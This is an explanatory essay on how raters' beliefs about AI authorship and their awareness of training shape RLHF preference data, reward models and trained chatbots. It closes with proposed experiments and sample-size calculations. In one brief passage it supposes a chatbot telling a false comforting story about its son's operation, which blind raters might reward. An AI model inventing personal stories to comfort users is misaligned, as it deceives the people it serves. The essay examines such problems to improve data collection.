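Politeness can inflate absolute ratings without changing which reply is rated higher. If users add one star when a chatbot asks for its own rating, replies worth 2 and 3 stars receive 3 and 4, so a developer can still tell which is better. But the extra star can mislead a developer who compares ratings collected in different ways. Suppose the old version of a chatbot asks for its own ratings and averages 3.9, while users rate the new version on a separate form and it averages 3.6. The new version looks worse even if the old one would have averaged only 3.4 on the form.

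Politeness may also narrow the gap between ratings. A user who privately thinks two replies deserve 2 and 4 stars might give them 3.5 and 4.5, which halves the gap. On a scale of whole stars, replies worth 3 and 4 might both receive a 4. With thumbs up and down, a mediocre reply might get the same thumbs up as an excellent one. A user who has to choose between two replies can't rate them equally out of politeness.

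The two kinds of data also combine disagreements differently. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a model fitted to absolute scores by least squares, the usual method, learns the average score across all the hidden contexts, while a model fitted to comparisons ranks replies by how often they beat the alternatives (the Borda count in voting theory). Suppose eight raters like a sympathetic reply one point more than a plain one, while two find sympathy from a machine repellent and like it five points less. The sympathetic reply wins 80% of the comparisons, but its average score is 0.2 points lower. A few people with strong feelings about machines can therefore determine which reply scores higher on a rating scale, even when the majority outvotes them in comparisons.

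The arithmetic is more certain than the psychological effect it assumes. Larger studies did not replicate the original finding that people are polite to a computer when it asks about itself, so the extra star may be rare.

### Case 4: the prompts people write

In the first three cases, belief changes how people judge replies. It can also change what people write, and therefore which replies they judge. Suppose 60 of a chatbot's 1,000 users would ask about their drinking if they thought only software processed their messages, but only 20 would if they thought an employee might read them. Even if those 20 judge the replies fairly, the reward model gets a third as many examples about drinking, which makes its estimates for that subject about 1.7 times as uncertain (the square root of 3). If nobody asks about drinking, the reward model has to extrapolate from other subjects, such as diet.

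The pooled experiments found no clear average effect of a machine partner on self-disclosure, so this gap may be small for most subjects. The evidence for a difference in style is better. Zhang and Yu found that people write less politely to chatbots than to human agents. To test whether this difference affects a model's performance, they trained a language model to recognise what customers wanted, using 13,000 customers' messages to human agents, then tested it on 1,357 messages to chatbots.

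Adding terse and formal rewrites of the training messages raised accuracy by 2.9% relative to training on the originals alone. Training only on the terse rewrites lowered it by 2.6%, even though people supposedly tend to send chatbots terse messages. Rewriting the chatbot users' messages to resemble those sent to human agents also lowered accuracy, by 1.9%. Zhang and Yu credit the improvement to the variety of styles, but the combined training set was also about three times as large, which could explain some of it. The model sorted requests rather than scoring replies, so the result applies to reward models only by analogy.

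Another problem is that the same people write the prompts and judge the replies. People who turn to a chatbot for comfort may write about their troubles and prefer warm replies, while people who distrust its sympathy may ask about spreadsheets and prefer brief ones. Judging by the data, everyone who mentions a trouble would then seem to want warmth, even a sceptic who asks about his divorce because he needs to know the law.

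*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) studies this kind of confounding, in which users' aims are correlated with the types of prompt they write. Assigning prompt types at random removes the correlation. For chatbots, that would mean giving the sceptic somebody else's message about a divorce, but he would then be judging sympathy meant for another person, which may matter less to him than sympathy for himself.

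### From the raters to the chatbot

Collecting more data does not remove an effect that pushes choices in one direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) shows this with a short calculation. The paper studies raters whose distressing work changes what they prefer, but the same algebra applies to beliefs. If a fraction f of the judgments come from people whose state shifts their chance of preferring response A by δ, the overall chance shifts by f × δ, however many judgments the company collects. With a fifth of the judgments affected and a shift of 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53% to 47%.

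Training can then enlarge the difference. Developers usually reward the chatbot for high scores but penalise it for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. In the ideal solution, the new probability of each reply is proportional to its old probability times e^(r/λ), where r is the reward and λ is the strength of the penalty.

If the chatbot at first gives each of the two replies about insomnia half the time, and λ is 0.1, the trained chatbot gives the warm reply 82% of the time with the higher weight on warmth and 18% of the time with the lower weight. The raters' choices differed by only eight percentage points. Real training stops short of this ideal, and the value of λ is invented, so the example shows only that training can amplify a small difference between raters.

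The closest experimental evidence that the conditions of data collection affect a trained model comes from *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023). The researchers randomly assigned 917 people to five versions of a task that involved labelling 3,000 tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. People labelled 26.8% of the tweets as hate speech when the questions about hate speech and offensive language appeared on one screen, and 33.5% when they went through all their tweets for hate speech first and then again for offensive language.

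Kern and colleagues then trained a separate set of language models on each version's labels, and the models' predictions differed although the tweets were the same. Different people labelled each set, so some disagreement would have occurred even with identical screens. Still, if the number of screens can affect a trained model, a belief about the author plausibly could too.

The table separates what experiments have shown from what is still inference.

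| Step | Experimental support | Still inferred |
|---|---|---|
| **Belief changes the rating of a text** | Random labels, as in Reis and colleagues | That trained, paid raters react like ordinary readers |
| **Belief changes the choice between two texts** | Random labels in Zhu and colleagues | That it does so when both texts come from an AI |
| **Conditions of collection change a trained model** | Random screen layouts in Kern and colleagues | That beliefs do the same, and that reward models are affected |
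| **Training enlarges the difference** | None that involves beliefs; the formula predicts it | The size of the effect in any real chatbot |

### Which belief makes a judgment valid

An effect of belief that survives training may reflect how users will react, rather than a bias. People who use ChatGPT know they are talking to a program. If they find "I feel for you" hollow from a program, a rater who knows a program wrote it and marks it down is predicting their reaction correctly. A rater who thinks a nurse wrote it is judging a situation that users will never be in. On this view, developers should tell raters the truth about who wrote the replies and leave the effect of that knowledge in the data.

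Knowing the author also helps raters notice false claims, such as a chatbot's comforting story about its son's operation, which blind raters might reward.

The case for blind judgments is that beliefs about AI can be wrong, and a rater who doesn't know the source of an answer has to look for faults in the answer itself. A rater who knows that an answer about colonoscopy came from an AI may trust it less because she remembers a chatbot's mistakes from 2023. If the answer is correct, her low rating contains no information about the text and could steer training away from good medical advice. Her opinion of AI may also be out of date by the time the model reaches users.

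Blind judgments are also the relevant ones when the user will pass the text on. If a woman asks for help with a letter to her estranged sister, she will send it under her own name, and her sister won't think a machine wrote it. A rater who discounts the draft's warmth because it came from a machine is therefore making a mistake. The same discount may be justified when the reply is meant to comfort the woman herself.

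However, raters who are not told who wrote a text may still guess, and some resent not knowing, so hiding the author does not make them neutral. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), an experiment on how people judge comments containing faulty reasoning, participants ranked comments with no disclosed source below even those labelled as AI. Labels do not fully determine what raters believe either, because some participants disputed or reinterpreted the labels when a comment's style did not match their expectations.

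The choice between informed and blind raters is part of a wider argument about what preference data measure. In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) treat collecting these data as a survey and argue that current practice falls short of survey standards, including construct validity, which means that a question measures what it is supposed to measure. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should establish construct validity before deciding how to combine different people's answers.

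Some answers may not reflect any opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues found a rater who gave the same exchange, "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?", scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Repeating questions exposes raters like this one, but not those who consistently interpret a question in an unintended way. For example, one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive.

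What a person believes about her partner could produce the same problem within her own answers. She might take "helpful" to mean comforting when she thinks a friend wrote the reply, and informative when she thinks a machine did. Her answers would be stable and sincere under either belief. To determine which reading is right, a developer has to decide what the question is for and say so in the instructions.

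### Raters who set norms

Raters who know their choices will train an AI may choose what they think an AI ought to do rather than what they themselves prefer. In Treiman and colleagues' experiments, people who believed they were training an AI rejected more unfair offers, at a cost to themselves. Whether this distorts the data depends on what the developer wanted raters to report.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* distinguishes three roles for raters, who can extend the designers' own judgment to new cases, provide evidence about some fact or about what the public thinks, or exercise authority over the system as representatives of the public. A rater who rejects flattery on principle gives the wrong answer if the company wants evidence about which replies users enjoy, but she does what the company asked if it wants the public to decide how its chatbot should behave. She can do the latter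 properly only if she knows that her choice will have consequences.

A good argument for the second use is that people often want rules that restrain what they would choose in the moment, and ratings of single replies will rarely show this unless someone asks about it.

But raters may not be the right people to decide how a model should behave. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* argues that they have authority only if they represent the population and developers accept their decisions, and the small groups of contractors behind many datasets do not represent the population. Raters may also choose without careful thought. Treiman and colleagues conclude that people training an AI rely more on intuition than on deliberation. Wouter Kool, one of the researchers, told WashU that participants may not have been thinking about future consequences and "could just be taking the easy way out".

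Raters who want to influence the model also have a reason to exaggerate. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that people can sometimes bring the learned scores closer to what they want by misreporting their preferences, just as voters can vote tactically. Someone who thinks chatbots are slightly too flattering might reject every friendly reply to make the model less so.

Mixing the two kinds of judgment is worse than choosing either, because the reward model would learn a compromise between what some people enjoy and what others think is right. Developers could avoid this by asking both "Which reply would you rather receive?" and "Which reply should an AI give to people in this situation?" They could then train on the two sets of answers separately and decide openly which should take priority when they conflict.

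### Checks a developer could run

Developers could measure most of these effects by adding small experiments to their ordinary data collection.

The first experiment would vary what raters know about the author. On a small random share of the work, the developer would tell half of the raters that an AI wrote both replies and tell the other half nothing. Both groups would judge the same pairs of one warm reply and one informative reply. A constant penalty for AI authorship would apply equally to both replies and so wouldn't affect the choice between them. If the informed group chose the warm reply less often, the second case would therefore be the likely explanation. Labels saying that a person wrote a reply would sharpen the contrast, but some of them would be false, and the developer would have to tell raters so afterwards.

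For absolute ratings, the chatbot could ask some randomly chosen users for a rating, and an independent survey company could ask others about the same replies. Comparing the averages would show how much users inflate their ratings when the chatbot asks, and comparing the spreads would show whether politeness narrows the range of ratings they give.

Raters should also say who they think wrote each reply, roughly as the students in *Too Good to Be Real?* did. It would be better to ask this on a separate page after the judgment, so that the question doesn't prompt the belief. The developer should still compare raters by the label they received, not by the belief they report, to keep the groups random.

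Statistical methods can't fully replace this record. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that identifying hidden types of rater requires rankings of three or more replies, not just choices between two. Siththaranjan and colleagues' method estimates a range of possible scores for each reply instead of a single score. A wide range is a sign that something hidden is dividing the raters, but it does not show whether the cause is a belief about the author, a difference in taste or a change in the instructions.

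To measure how knowing about training affects raters, the developer could randomly choose which raters are told that their judgments will train the model. This notice would have to be true, so the developer would train on that group's judgments and use the other group's only for evaluation. Each rater should stay in one group, since people in Treiman and colleagues' experiments kept up their changed behaviour after the training had ended. The notice should also be hard to skip, because only people who read the details behaved differently in the later experiments.

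The number of raters depends on the size of the effect. For a comparison of two group averages, with the usual 5% threshold for significance and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

people. The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. An effect of d = 0.27, like the one Reis and colleagues found for empathy, needs 15.7 / 0.073, or about 215 people per group. An effect of d = 0.1 needs about 1,570. Reis and colleagues had 350 per group because they wanted a 95% chance of detecting an effect of that size, which replaces the 0.84 with 1.64.

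For choices between two replies, a developer would need about 700 independent choices per group to detect the shift in the second case, from 53.7% to 46.3% before rounding. Choices by the same person are not independent, and neither are those of colleagues who share an office and a supervisor. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the required number by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of choices in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between them. If each rater makes ten choices and ρ is 0.1, the developer would need about 1,330 choices per group, from 133 raters.

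Clustering by workplace can be far more damaging. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with the same correlation of 0.1, provide as much information as 48 independent raters. Developers should therefore assign labels and notices to individuals within each workplace rather than give each office one version.

To show that an effect reaches the chatbot, which none of these checks would do, the developer would have to train one reward model on the judgments of informed raters and another on those of blind raters, then have both score the same new replies. Two more models, trained on random halves of a single group, would show how much reward models differ by chance. If the informed and blind models disagreed about warm replies more than these two did, the raters' belief would have affected the reward model.

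Only the companies that collect the data could currently do this at full scale. Lambert notes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect them. Outside researchers could run a smaller version with a few thousand comparisons and an open language model.
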